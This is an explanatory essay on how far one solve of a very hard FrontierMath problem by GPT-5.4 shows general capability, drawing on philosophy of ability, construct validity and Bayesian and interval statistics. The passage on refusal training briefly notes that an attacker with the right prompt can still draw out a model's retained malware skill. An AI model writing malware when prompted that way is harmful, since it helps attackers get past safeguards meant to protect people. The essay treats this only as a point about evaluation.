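# What a solved hard benchmark problem shows about an AI system's general capability

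## What is in doubt when an AI system solves one very hard problem?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to AI systems to measure and compare what the systems can do. The hardest benchmarks contain problems that no system solves for months after they appear. When a system finally solves one, it may have gained a general ability, such as doing mathematics at that level or writing programs of that kind. But it could have reached the correct answer in several ways, and how well we should expect it to do on the next problem depends on which one it used.

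A case from March 2026 is useful because the failures are on record along with the success. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, wrote one of the problems in Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. No AI model had solved his problem before. Epoch had early access to OpenAI's then-new GPT-5.4 and ran it ten extra times on Tier 4 at very high reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved Naskręcki's problem in one of those runs.

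When the best model solved 6.3% of Tier 4, Naskręcki called AI "a very advanced calculator" that lacked any understanding of deep mathematics. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Artificial intelligence loses to mathematicians!* quotes the remark. He now wrote on X that the solution "feels almost human", and wrote of his "personal move 37". Move 37 is the move with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised professional players in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

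Yet the model solved the problem in only one of its eleven runs, so caution was as reasonable as astonishment. In a longer post, reprinted in Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, Naskręcki himself wrote that such a solution might show "merely the frontier of current progress, not a core capability of every run". He also expected these "early birds" to be followed by a radical change in quality. Tier 4 scores did rise steeply afterwards, reaching 98% six months later by OpenAI's own figure in *GPT-6 Astra*.

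NDTV and other outlets reported one success in eleven attempts, while Epoch AI mentions ten runs. The counts agree because Epoch describes its ten runs as "additional" to the ordinary run used for the headline score. Epoch does not give the total itself, but *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* lists eleven independent runs under identical conditions and one correct answer, or 9.1%. Naskręcki produced this short document with the help of an AI coding tool, and Epoch approved its release. The 9.1% rate applies to GPT-5.4 at one setting. GPT-5.4 Pro, a separate variant, did not solve the problem in its own Tier 4 run.

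### What happens in an attempt

A *problem* is a single test item with a stated question and a criterion of success. An *attempt*, or run, is one independent try at it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls these a "task" and a "trial", and recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. The *grader* is the program, model or human expert that decides whether the result counts. A *solve* is an attempt that the grader accepts.

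A language model by itself only produces text. Its *harness* is the software that gives it instructions, tools and some form of memory. A benchmark always measures the model and the harness together, along with the budget and any human help. In this report, *system* means all of these together.

Epoch AI publishes the package for FrontierMath, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives the rules in force when GPT-5.4 was tested. The model may reason at length and run Python code, with each call limited to 30 seconds. It has a budget of a million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), and the harness forces it to answer at 660,000 tokens. It submits a small Python function that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The *score* is the share of problems solved, so each of the 48 private problems in Tier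 4 is worth about two percentage points.

In November 2025 Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models kept running out, so a failure before that date and a success after it may reflect the budget as much as the models. All-or-nothing grading also hides differences between wrong answers. Three of the failed runs on Naskręcki's problem ended in numerical guesses that were, by Naskręcki's account, 6.4% to 6.8% too high, and two others submitted zero, but all five earned the same mark. The grader checks only the answer, so a lucky guess would earn the same mark as a sound derivation.

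### How FrontierMath is built

Epoch designed FrontierMath to make correct guesses very unlikely. The original announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), requires problems to be new and unpublished, with answers that a computer can check. These answers are typically large whole numbers or more complicated mathematical objects. The problems should also be "guessproof", meaning that someone has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics.

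Blind luck with the final number is the one explanation of the solve that can be dismissed almost at once. If each guess had exactly a 1% chance of being right, eleven independent guesses would produce at least one hit about 10% of the time. But 1% is a ceiling, and the chance for Naskręcki's problem is far lower. He told Science in Poland's *Polish mathematician reveals secrets behind AI test that no human could pass* that the answer was meant to be a very large number so that a model could not stumble on it. If the number has at least nine digits, the three runs that did guess missed by millions.

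The benchmark grew in stages to 350 problems by March 2026, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. A dozen of the problems were made public as samples. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 as roughly undergraduate (20%), graduate (40%) and research level (40%). Tier 4 is harder, and its problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The same source considers web search legitimate for systems that have it, because the problems are not online and working mathematicians look things up too.

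What a solve can show depends partly on how the Tier 4 problems were made. For a two-day symposium in 2025, Epoch AI asked each participant to bring a problem that tests mastery of a particular technique from their own research. Groups of specialists then made the problems harder to solve with the strategies AI models used at the time, and discarded many. Naskręcki's problem has a 13-page solution, and he thought a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to find an approach. Press reports that he spent twenty years designing it seem to exaggerate his remark that he had "curated" the task for that long. Polskie Radio reported in August 2025 that he had drawn on fifteen years of research, which doesn't mean he spent that long designing the problem.

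A Tier 4 problem is a narrow test, chosen because earlier models failed on it, so it is far from a random sample of research mathematics. Solving one is evidence about a system's ability with one technique, in an area where earlier models were weak.

How far to trust a result on FrontierMath depends partly on whether the AI's developer had access to the problem. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions; Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If leaked problems had inflated the result, OpenAI's models would probably do better on the 28. Epoch found instead that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. Garry's List says Naskręcki's problem was among those withheld from OpenAI, but Epoch's post does not identify it as one of them, so this remains uncertain.

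The benchmark also contains errors. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second round of review that about one problem in twenty needed correction, which was far too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all problems. Of the fifty problems in Tier 4, it corrected twelve and removed seven. Such errors can cause correct answers to be marked wrong as well as wrong answers to be marked correct. In January 2026 Epoch AI discovered that a faulty grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem from five different model configurations. In Naskręcki's case, the problem's author read the solution himself and judged it good mathematics, which is better evidence than any grader's verdict.

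### Two readings, and the three questions inside them

People usually argue about such a result as if there were two options. One is that the system has a *general capability*, meaning that it succeeds at some stated rate across a stated class of problems that includes the solved one. The other is that the solve is an *edge case*, meaning that the success does not carry over to similar problems or repeated attempts because it rested on luck, a shortcut, heavy search or an unusually good fit between system and problem.

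Someone who calls the success a fluke may be denying any of at least three things: that the system reached the answer by the ability the problem was meant to test, that it can do so again (*repeatability*), or that the success extends to comparable problems (*breadth*). Replying that the proof is sound addresses only one of them.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. Suppose a benchmark's questions are about how many ways dominoes can cover a given floor, and its designers want to test skill at finding counting arguments.

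- A system with web access finds the number for one floor in an old published table. It will find the table again tomorrow, so the solve repeats. But it used no counting argument, and it is helpless with any floor that the table omits.
- Another system finds a sound counting argument for that floor in one run out of thirty and gets lost in the rest. Here the ability is the right one and the solve hardly ever repeats.
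- A third derives the right number every time for rectangular floors, by proper reasoning, and fails as soon as the floor has a hole in it. The success is genuine and repeatable but narrow.
- Now take a system that has a one-in-ten chance on each floor, whatever its shape. Any particular solve looks like a fluke when someone reruns it, yet the ability stretches across the whole class.
- Finally, a system writes a program that lists every covering one by one. Since the designers happened to choose small floors, it solves the entire benchmark on every run without a single counting argument. It will fail on the first large floor that a customer brings.

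In the last case, the system solves every problem in the benchmark on every run but still lacks the skill the benchmark is meant to test. More runs and more problems from the benchmark would therefore not settle whether the system has that skill.

For Naskręcki's problem, the answers to the three questions do not all support either reading. The evidence of ability is favourable, since an expert who knows the intended solution read the model's and admired it. The evidence of repeatability is poor, and it looks worse than if the failed runs had made careless slips, because they mostly lacked an idea. Naskręcki divides the official solution into seven steps. All eleven runs made at least partial progress on the first two. Only the successful run fully worked out the third, fifth and seventh, and the seventh, a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation, was entirely missing from nine of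 the eleven. The best failed run completed four steps. The document's total scores do not always match its table of steps, so this coarse pattern deserves more weight than the document's averages.

The breadth of GPT-5.4's ability is harder to judge. Over the ten extra runs, Epoch AI found that it solved 38% of Tier 4 at least once, so Naskręcki's problem was hardly its only success at this level. It is unclear how many of those problems it would solve again on a rerun, and an earlier comparison suggests caution. GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, went through Tier 4 twice in 2025, once in OpenAI's web app and once in Epoch's own harness. It solved six problems each time and eight in all, so only four of the six solved in one run were also solved in the other.

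### Who needs to know

Different people can look at a record of one success in eleven and need different things from it.

A rare solve is useful to a forecaster who wants to know what systems will do routinely in a year or two. Even if the current model never repeats it, it may indicate what the next model will do reliably. This is why Epoch also counts the problems that any model has solved in any run. By March 2026, that count was 20 of the 48 problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* uses the same kind of count to estimate the most that the models of October 2025 could have solved on FrontierMath with unlimited tries.

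A firm buying a system cares how it performs on an ordinary day, with one attempt and nobody standing by with an answer key. Anthropic distinguishes between "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?" Evaluators measure the first with pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and the second with pass^k (all of them do). The firm also needs the system to handle the range of its own work, and a strong record in mathematics may not show that it can. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led every other model on Epoch's combined index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the corresponding index for software engineering.

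Safety evaluators are in nearly the opposite position. If the task is breaking into a hospital's network, one success in eleven is alarming, since an attacker can try eleven times. They also may not much care whether the system used the ability the test's designers had in mind, because an unforeseen shortcut still gets the attacker into the network. They need some assurance that a run of failures reflects a real limit, and that the system would not succeed with a better harness or a larger budget.

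Whether scientists need to know about an AI system's failures depends on their aims, but those who study AI itself do. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) accepts recent AI results in research mathematics as an "existence proof" that such contributions are possible, but argues that the field still lacks a "denominator", a fixed list of problems against which to count them.

A mathematician who just wants a theorem can tolerate ten failures for one success if they can tell which is which. Naskręcki could, because he already knew the answer to his problem. Without it, the eleven transcripts would have been much less useful, because there was serious doubt in all of them, and even in the successful run the result was described as "our best guess". Open problems have no known answer to compare with, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems,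 requires every solution to be a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

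## What does it mean to say that a system has a capability?

If the philosopher Anthony Kenny is right about ability, a system can solve a problem without having the ability to solve it. In 1975 he described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. In Kenny's view, the player never had the ability to hit the bull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) presents the case as an objection to theories on which ability is a kind of possibility. Whatever happens is possible, so if ability followed the usual logic of possibility, a single hit would prove that the player had the ability.

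Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of ten, and this rate has held up over hundreds of attempts. This model differs somewhat from Kenny's darts player. A dart that lands at random on the scoring area of a standard board hits the bull less than once in a hundred throws, so someone who hits it one time in ten has some skill, even if they are unreliable. The same is true of the model if the problem is guessproof in FrontierMath's sense.

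Another of Kenny's examples fits the model better. Given a pack of cards, he can pick a card that is either red or black when asked, but he can't pick a red one when asked for red, or a black one when asked for black. Similarly, the model can produce fifty answers when asked, with a 99.5% chance that at least one is right. But it can't produce the right one when asked, which matters a great deal to anyone without an answer key.

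### How much success is enough?

One natural approach is to define ability by a rate of success. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, ties it to success across a sufficient share of possible situations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to.

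The model succeeds in a tenth of the relevant situations if those are reruns of the same problem. If they are attempts at other problems of the same kind, the proportion could be anything from near zero to well above one half, and the hundreds of reruns don't measure it directly. The proportion required for a capability also varies. Succeeding three times in ten is very good for a baseball hitter but unacceptable for a surgeon. So "the model can solve this problem" may be true when said by a mathematician with time to check and false when said by a software buyer, even though they agree on the facts.

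A success rate also doesn't show whether a system has any control over the result. The philosopher Alfred Mele points out that someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in a simple sense, but that another sense of "able" requires some control over the result. If she wants a six every time, she gets one in a sixth of her throws. That beats the model's one in ten, so any threshold low enough to credit the model with an ability would credit her too. A higher threshold for dice could exclude her, but only because it was chosen to do so. The real difference is that the model's answers change when it gets a different problem, while she would roll just as many sixes if she wanted a two.

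The conditions matter as well as the rate. Philosophers say that a trained tennis player at the service line, with racket and ball, has the *specific* ability to serve. She has only the *general* ability when she is miles from any court and has no racket. A benchmark measures something close to specific ability, namely success with particular tools, a particular budget and a particular way of submitting an answer. A model that needs to run code to finish a calculation may fail when it can't run code and still have the general ability, as the player does without her racket.

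This use of "general" has little to do with breadth. The philosopher Simon Kittle calls an ability *global* if an agent can exercise it across a wide range of circumstances, and *local* if the range is narrow. A player who can serve only on a windless day on a good court has a general ability that is very local. When people doubt that an AI system's success is "general", they usually mean that it may be local in something like this sense, tied to one problem or one way of posing it.

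### What "trying" can mean for a model

Jaster's proportion counts only situations in which the agent intends to act. An older theory, the conditional analysis, has a similar restriction, since on this theory someone has an ability if and only if they would succeed if they tried. To apply either theory, we need to know what it is to intend or try, which is far from clear for a language model.

Philosophers of AI have adapted the idea in what they call the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, or CAMA. On this view, a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the test questions when it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the tools and the method for choosing each next word. A model "tries" to do a task when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task, so the term doesn't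 imply that models have a will.

CAMA includes a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is right, but it would still be 57 if the user replaced 23 with 24, so the model was not adding. An evaluator using CAMA asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and checks how reliably the model succeeds on the rest.

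This works well for addition, which a capable model gets right nearly every time, but badly for a model that solves a hard problem in one attempt of ten. If the evaluator rewords the problem without changing its meaning, the model will give a wrong answer nine times out of ten. The correct answer therefore fails the requirement to stay the same, and the evaluator must discard it as a non-attempt. Most of the wrong answers must be discarded too, since they also vary from run to run. On a strict reading, the model has hardly attempted the problem, even if it wrote pages of relevant mathematics.

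We can fix this by comparing rates instead of single outputs. If the model still gives the right answer about one time in ten after the problem is reworded, and gives the new right answer about as often when the problem itself is changed, then its answers do track the problem. But this takes dozens of runs on each version, and someone has to solve the changed version first, which is a lot of work for a problem like Naskręcki's. CAMA allows other ways of establishing what an output was directed at, including examining the model's internal workings. For a single hard problem, the easiest way is probably to have an expert read the successful derivation.

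There is a further difficulty in throwing non-attempts away. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, raises it against Jaster's proportion, using a person called Emma who always manages to take a sweet from a bowl if she tries. Now and then a lapse, such as a moment's distraction, stops her from even trying. Her ability is slightly fallible, but a count restricted to the occasions on which she tries makes it perfect. With a model the gap can be much larger, because the chance of success is a product:

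P(success) = P(trying) × P(success, given trying)

A model that gives up in nine runs out of ten but succeeds whenever it tries would pass under CAMA with a perfect record on its attempts, but anyone who depends on it would get a solution only one time in ten. CAMA's proponents warn against trusting a success rate based on very few attempts, and they recommend reporting how often a model tries when people need to know that.

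Two of GPT-5.4's eleven runs on Naskręcki's problem ended with the model submitting zero. If the model would have submitted zero whatever the numbers in the problem, the behavioural test would discard both runs, and the success rate would rise from one in eleven to one in nine. But both runs had made some progress on the solution, and giving up halfway is a common way to fail at hard mathematics, so they should count as failed attempts.

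The distinction between the two factors matters when a model has learned to refuse. Training that stops a model from writing malware may lower the chance that it tries but leave its skill intact, so an attacker who finds the right prompt can still use that skill. If the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. CAMA would then seem to credit it with an ability that most people would say it had lost. The older conditional analysis faces the same problem when applied to people. Keith Lehrer's example is a man with such a horror of red sweets that he can't bring himself to choose one, though he would take one if he chose to.

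### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished in 1965 between *competence*, which is what speakers know of their language, and *performance*, which is how they use it on a given occasion. If a tired or interrupted speaker garbles a sentence, that doesn't show they have forgotten the grammar. J. L. Austin made a similar point about a very short putt he had missed, insisting that he could have holed it on that occasion and in exactly those conditions. Storrs-Fox notes that some philosophers disagree and grant Austin only a general ability to hole such putts.

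*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models, drawing on work by Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf. A model may do worse than its competence allows because the task makes additional demands, the model runs short of computation, or its internal mechanisms interfere with one another. On FrontierMath, for example, a model may derive the right number but fail at the additional demand of writing the Python function in which it must submit the answer. It may also run short of computation by using up its tokens.

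The best-known example is a model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry". A language model receives the word as fragments, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters, so Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a limit of perception rather than reasoning. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that such limits can spoil comparisons between humans and machines, because identical test conditions may hold back one but not the other. A fair comparison may require testing them differently.

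If a model's supporters can blame every wrong answer on performance, no result can count against its competence, and the claim that it has the competence is empty. They should at least be able to predict when a failure will disappear. If the model fails on "strawberry" because it reads the word in fragments, it should do better when the letters are spaced out. If it fails because of a limited token budget, a tenfold increase should help. The ten failed runs on Naskręcki's problem are hard to excuse this way, since the successful run had the same tools and budget, and most of the failed runs lacked the idea that the problem was designed to test.

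A success can also misrepresent competence, as the model that answers 57 to everything shows. A leaked solution, a hint from a human helper or a lucky guess can raise performance above competence, just as distraction can lower it. Such false successes are less likely than false failures on a guessproof problem, because almost anything can derail a long derivation but very few accidents lead to a correct nine-digit number. A single success on such a problem is therefore stronger evidence for competence than a single failure is against it. But the accidents that do produce right answers tend to be systematic. A model that has memorised the solution will give it on every run, so a perfect record on one problem cannot exclude memorisation.

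### Explaining the successes and failures together

Most hard cases involve both successes and failures. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on everyone else's. The tutor begins to suspect that he has been reusing questions and that she has memorised the answers. This is an *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. Sceptics about AI often reason in the same way. They argue that a model with some ability would succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough, so if it fails on one, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere.

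Grzankowski and colleagues object that a failure doesn't show that a system lacks an ability if something else explains the failure equally well and leaves the ability intact. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though it was Noah who built the Ark. We wouldn't conclude that they cannot tell Moses from Noah, because the question's familiar pattern makes the name easy to overlook. Grzankowski and colleagues are concerned with whether language models have minds, but the same reasoning applies to mathematics. It also applies to successes, which are evidence of an ability only if nothing else explains them equally well.

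GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem in one of eleven runs under identical conditions. It seems to have had most of the pieces and only occasionally found the ideas that connect them. The failed runs all made a start, and nearly all of them missed the symmetry in the last step. This explanation fits the results better than a blind guess, which would not account for a derivation that the problem's author read and admired, or full command of the method, which would not account for the ten failures. An easy test would be to give the model the symmetry as a hint, which should sharply raise its success rate if the explanation is right.

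The same method applies to stranger mixtures of success and failure, such as *Potemkin understanding*, in which a model defines a concept correctly but then fails to apply it. Whether to credit the model with the concept depends on whether something other than understanding could have produced the definition, and whether something other than a lack of understanding could have caused the failure.

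### From one problem to "mathematics"

Even a complete explanation of those eleven runs would cover only one problem. Someone who says that a system can do mathematics is claiming an ability that nobody observes directly. Psychologists have worried about such claims since at least 1955, when Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of *construct validity*. A construct is a quality that a test is supposed to reflect, such as anxiety or intelligence. No single result defines it, so the tester needs a theory of how it should show up and must check whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. Michael Kane later proposed writing out the case as an argument, in which each step from the score to the conclusion needs its own support.

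Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures the intended ability, and all of them apply to AI benchmarks. Different tests of the same ability should give similar results (*convergent validity*). A test should also be distinct from tests of other abilities; a mathematics benchmark, for example, shouldn't mostly measure coding or endurance. The test should also resemble the situations in which people will rely on the ability (*ecological validity*).

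Benchmark scores can be weak evidence even for an ability much simpler than solving hard problems, as Porada (2025) shows for coreference in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*. Coreference is the link between "Robert" and "he" in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school". Researchers have tested computers on it since at least the 1960s, yet the popular benchmarks define it in competing ways and rank models in different orders. Porada also found that language models with strong scores on the standard tests often failed after slight changes to the context that one would expect a person to handle. One of the papers behind the thesis is Porada and Jackie Cheung's *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*.

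Researchers can't agree on how to measure whether a program knows who "he" refers to in a sentence, so the much broader claim that a system "can do mathematics" deserves some suspicion. FrontierMath grades only final answers, while much of a mathematician's work consists of proving things and deciding what is worth proving. Epoch's June 2026 revision corrected faulty problems and answers, which makes it safer to treat a reported solve as correct, but it did not make the problems more representative of mathematics. Adding a benchmark with a different design, such as FrontierMath Erdős with its formal proofs, helps more with that, because a system that does well on both has passed two tests with different weaknesses.

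Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence, a hidden quality, and instead measure *generality*, defined as a model's expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks. With a finite list of tasks, you multiply the model's success on each by how often that task comes up, and add the results. They also want to see success plotted against difficulty, because one model may fail only on the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails only on trivial ones.

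This makes a claim much easier to check, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Dhar and colleagues illustrate their view with engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who aims for generality does best, while a rival who prepared only for handball and badminton fails at polo. But the successful engineer had all three sports on the list from the start, and the definition gives no assurance that the general robot could also play chess. Extending the claim to unlisted tasks requires some reason to think that they draw on the same ability, which is the kind of reason Cronbach and Meehl asked for. Whether one general factor lies behind scores in many fields is an empirical question.

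### A form for capability claims

A testable capability claim states that a particular system succeeds on a class of problems, under specified conditions, at a specified rate. The line between the system and the conditions is largely a matter of convention. CAMA treats the prompt and tools as conditions, whereas a benchmark score belongs to the model and its harness together. Either convention works if the claim is clear about which one it uses. The table sets out two claims that the GPT-5.4 results support and one that they do not.

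| Claim | System | Class of problems | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sometimes solves Naskręcki's problem | GPT-5.4 at very high reasoning effort, in Epoch's harness | That problem alone | One attempt, with the same settings each time | 1 of 11 |
| It can reach a good part of Tier 4 | The same | The problems in Tier 4 | Ten attempts at each, any success counts | 38% |
| It can do research mathematics | "GPT-5.4" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

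The first two rates measure different things, and 38% would mislead a buyer who expected that rate from a single attempt. The third claim is the most likely to appear in a headline, and no result could refute it, because any failure might lie outside the class or the conditions its author had in mind.

The class of problems is the hardest part of a capability claim to determine from a single solve. Naskręcki's problem belongs to the class of problems that use its technique, to Tier 4, to problems with a numerical answer, and to research mathematics as a whole, so one correct answer counts as a success in all of them. Evaluators should therefore name the class before they see the results. If they choose it afterwards, they can always define it narrowly enough around the successes to make the success rate look good.

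## How much should a single solve change our estimate?

Suppose an evaluator names a class of very hard problems before testing a new system, and considers only two hypotheses. The *broad* hypothesis is that the system solves 60% of such problems, and the *narrow* hypothesis is that it solves 2%. Earlier systems did badly, so she gives the broad hypothesis a 10% chance. She then picks one problem from the class and lets the system try it once. If it succeeds, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the broad hypothesis from 10% to about 77%.

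Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

If we write this out for both hypotheses and divide one line by the other, P(E) cancels:

P(broad given E) / P(narrow given E) = [P(E given broad) / P(E given narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)]

The left side is the *posterior odds*, and the last bracket is the *prior odds*. The middle bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, which Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, also call the Bayes factor. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis.

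A success had a 60% chance under the broad hypothesis and a 2% chance under the narrow one, so the likelihood ratio is 30. The prior odds were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 30 to 9, and the probability of the broad hypothesis rises from 10% to about 77%.

That's a large change for one result, but a high ratio doesn't always make a hypothesis likely. Orloff and Bloom give the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects one person in 15,000. Certain eye problems are ten times as common among people who have the disease, but someone with them still has less than a one in a thousand chance of having it. If the evaluator had given the broad hypothesis one chance in a thousand, the same solve would have raised that chance to only about 3%.

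### How many attempts were there?

The ratio of 30 holds only because the evaluator fixed the single attempt in advance. Imagine instead that a developer makes 100 attempts at problems from the class and announces only that the system has solved one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^n

If a narrow system has a 2% chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A broad system would be almost certain to do so. At least one success is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely from a broad system as from a narrow one, which raises the probability that the system is broad from 10% to 11%. Even with 35 attempts, the narrow system would have a better than even chance of at least one success.

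Disclosing the failures can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the evaluator tries the system once on each of ten different problems and it solves exactly one. The success multiplies the odds by 30, and each failure multiplies them by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. The results are independent under either hypothesis, so we can multiply these factors together. Four failures are enough to outweigh one success, and with nine the product is about 0.0094, a likelihood ratio of about 106 to 1 against the broad hypothesis.

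| What the evaluator learns | Chance if broad | Chance if narrow | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "broad", from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, fixed in advance, succeeded | 60% | 2% | 30 | 77% |
| At least one of 10 attempts succeeded | 99.99% | 18% | 5.5 | 38% |
| At least one of 100 attempts succeeded | almost 100% | 87% | 1.15 | 11% |
| Exactly one of 10 attempts succeeded | 0.16% | 17% | 1/106 | 0.1% |

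If exactly one of a system's ten attempts succeeds, it is also true that at least one did. Someone told only that at least one succeeded should become more confident that the system is broadly capable, while someone who sees all ten results should almost give up the idea.

Outsiders often don't know how many attempts a developer made, so they have to average over the possibilities. If a reader thinks one attempt and a hundred are equally likely, and that the developer would have kept quiet about a complete failure, the chance of an announcement is 80% for a broad system and 44% for a narrow one. The ratio falls from 30 to 1.8. Merely suspecting a long search can therefore remove most of the evidence, which is why the mathematician Terence Tao's criticism that announced AI results leave out the failures is important.

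Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian reaches the same conclusion about a quantity whether they chose it in advance or picked it out after seeing the data, because the conclusion already takes all the data into account (Senn, 2008). This is right, but it doesn't help the developer, because it makes selection irrelevant only when the evaluator has all ten results. If she has only the one success, her evidence is that somebody chose to show her a success, and she has to ask how likely that was under each hypothesis.

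### What one success can refute

A third hypothesis is that the system cannot solve such problems at all. If that were true, a success would have zero probability, so one success refutes the hypothesis, however many failures surround it. The record of one success in ten, which is strong evidence against a broad ability, therefore also rules out a total lack of it.

This holds only if we can rule out guessing and grader errors. If a system with no ability had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing an answer, it would get exactly one success in ten with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, against 17% for the narrow system. That ratio of nearly 17,000 all but rules out a system with no ability. But if a guess worked 1% of the time, the ratio would be only 1.8, and the success would hardly distinguish a narrow ability from none. FrontierMath's precautions against guessing therefore make a single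 solve far more informative than a single right answer on a multiple-choice test.

The ratio of 1 to 106 does not show that the narrow hypothesis is true, either. A system that solves 10% of such problems would have a 39% chance of solving exactly one in ten, which is higher than the chance for either the broad or the narrow system. The evaluator left out that rate when she considered only two hypotheses.

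### Which success rates fit the record?

We can calculate which success rates are compatible with the record, without choosing a few rates in advance. A 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes any rate that gives less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

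For one success in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. This excludes almost nothing, because a system with a 3% success rate sometimes succeeds on the first try. For one success in ten, the interval runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. For six successes in six attempts, it runs from 54% to 100%, so even a perfect record is compatible with a system that fails nearly half the time. For GPT-5.4's one success in eleven on Naskręcki's problem, it runs from 0.2% to 41%, which includes rates forty times lower and four times higher than the commonly quoted 9.1%.

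Error bars on benchmark scores usually rely on the central limit theorem, which lets statisticians treat the average of many results as if it followed a bell curve. They are badly wrong for records this small. For one success in ten, the usual formula gives a range from minus 9% to 29%, and for six in six it gives a range of zero width, which would mean the system never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They consider the exact interval somewhat too cautious and prefer either Wilson's (1927) approximate interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. For one in ten, these give 1.8% to 40% and 2.3% to 41%, so the choice among the three matters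 much less than avoiding the usual formula.

If n attempts produce no successes, the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit of 3/n on the success rate. It comes from setting (1−p)^n to 5% and solving for p, the success rate. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical trials, recommends it for samples above 30. The guide also warns that a drug isn't proven harmless just because no harm was observed among its users. Similarly, a hundred failures without a success are consistent with a success rate of up to 3%.

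Epoch AI ran such a test in October 2025. It drew ten FrontierMath problems at random from those that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 earlier runs, and gave the model 100 more attempts at each, all of which failed. The rule of three puts the success rate on each problem below 3%. This limit counts only the later 100 failures, because Epoch chose the problems for having failed the first 32 times. Including those 32 would wrongly lower the limit to 2.3%.

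### Problems that need several steps

A system can have considerable skill at the parts of a problem and still rarely solve the whole. In a deliberately crude model from Epoch, a problem takes k steps and the system gets each one right with probability p, so it solves the problem with probability p^k. With ten steps and a 50% chance at each, the system succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, and it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once. Epoch would still count such a problem as within the system's reach.

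GPT-5 could easily have failed all hundred extra attempts at a problem of this kind. If each of the ten problems had required ten steps, with an even chance of success at each step, the thousand attempts would still have produced no solution about 38% of the time. So Epoch could conclude that a hundred more tries at each problem would not lead GPT-5 to solve many more of them, but not that any of the ten was impossible for it.

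In this model, raising the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 80% raises the chance of solving the whole problem from 0.1% to 11%. This sensitivity is one reason forecasters are interested in rare solves.

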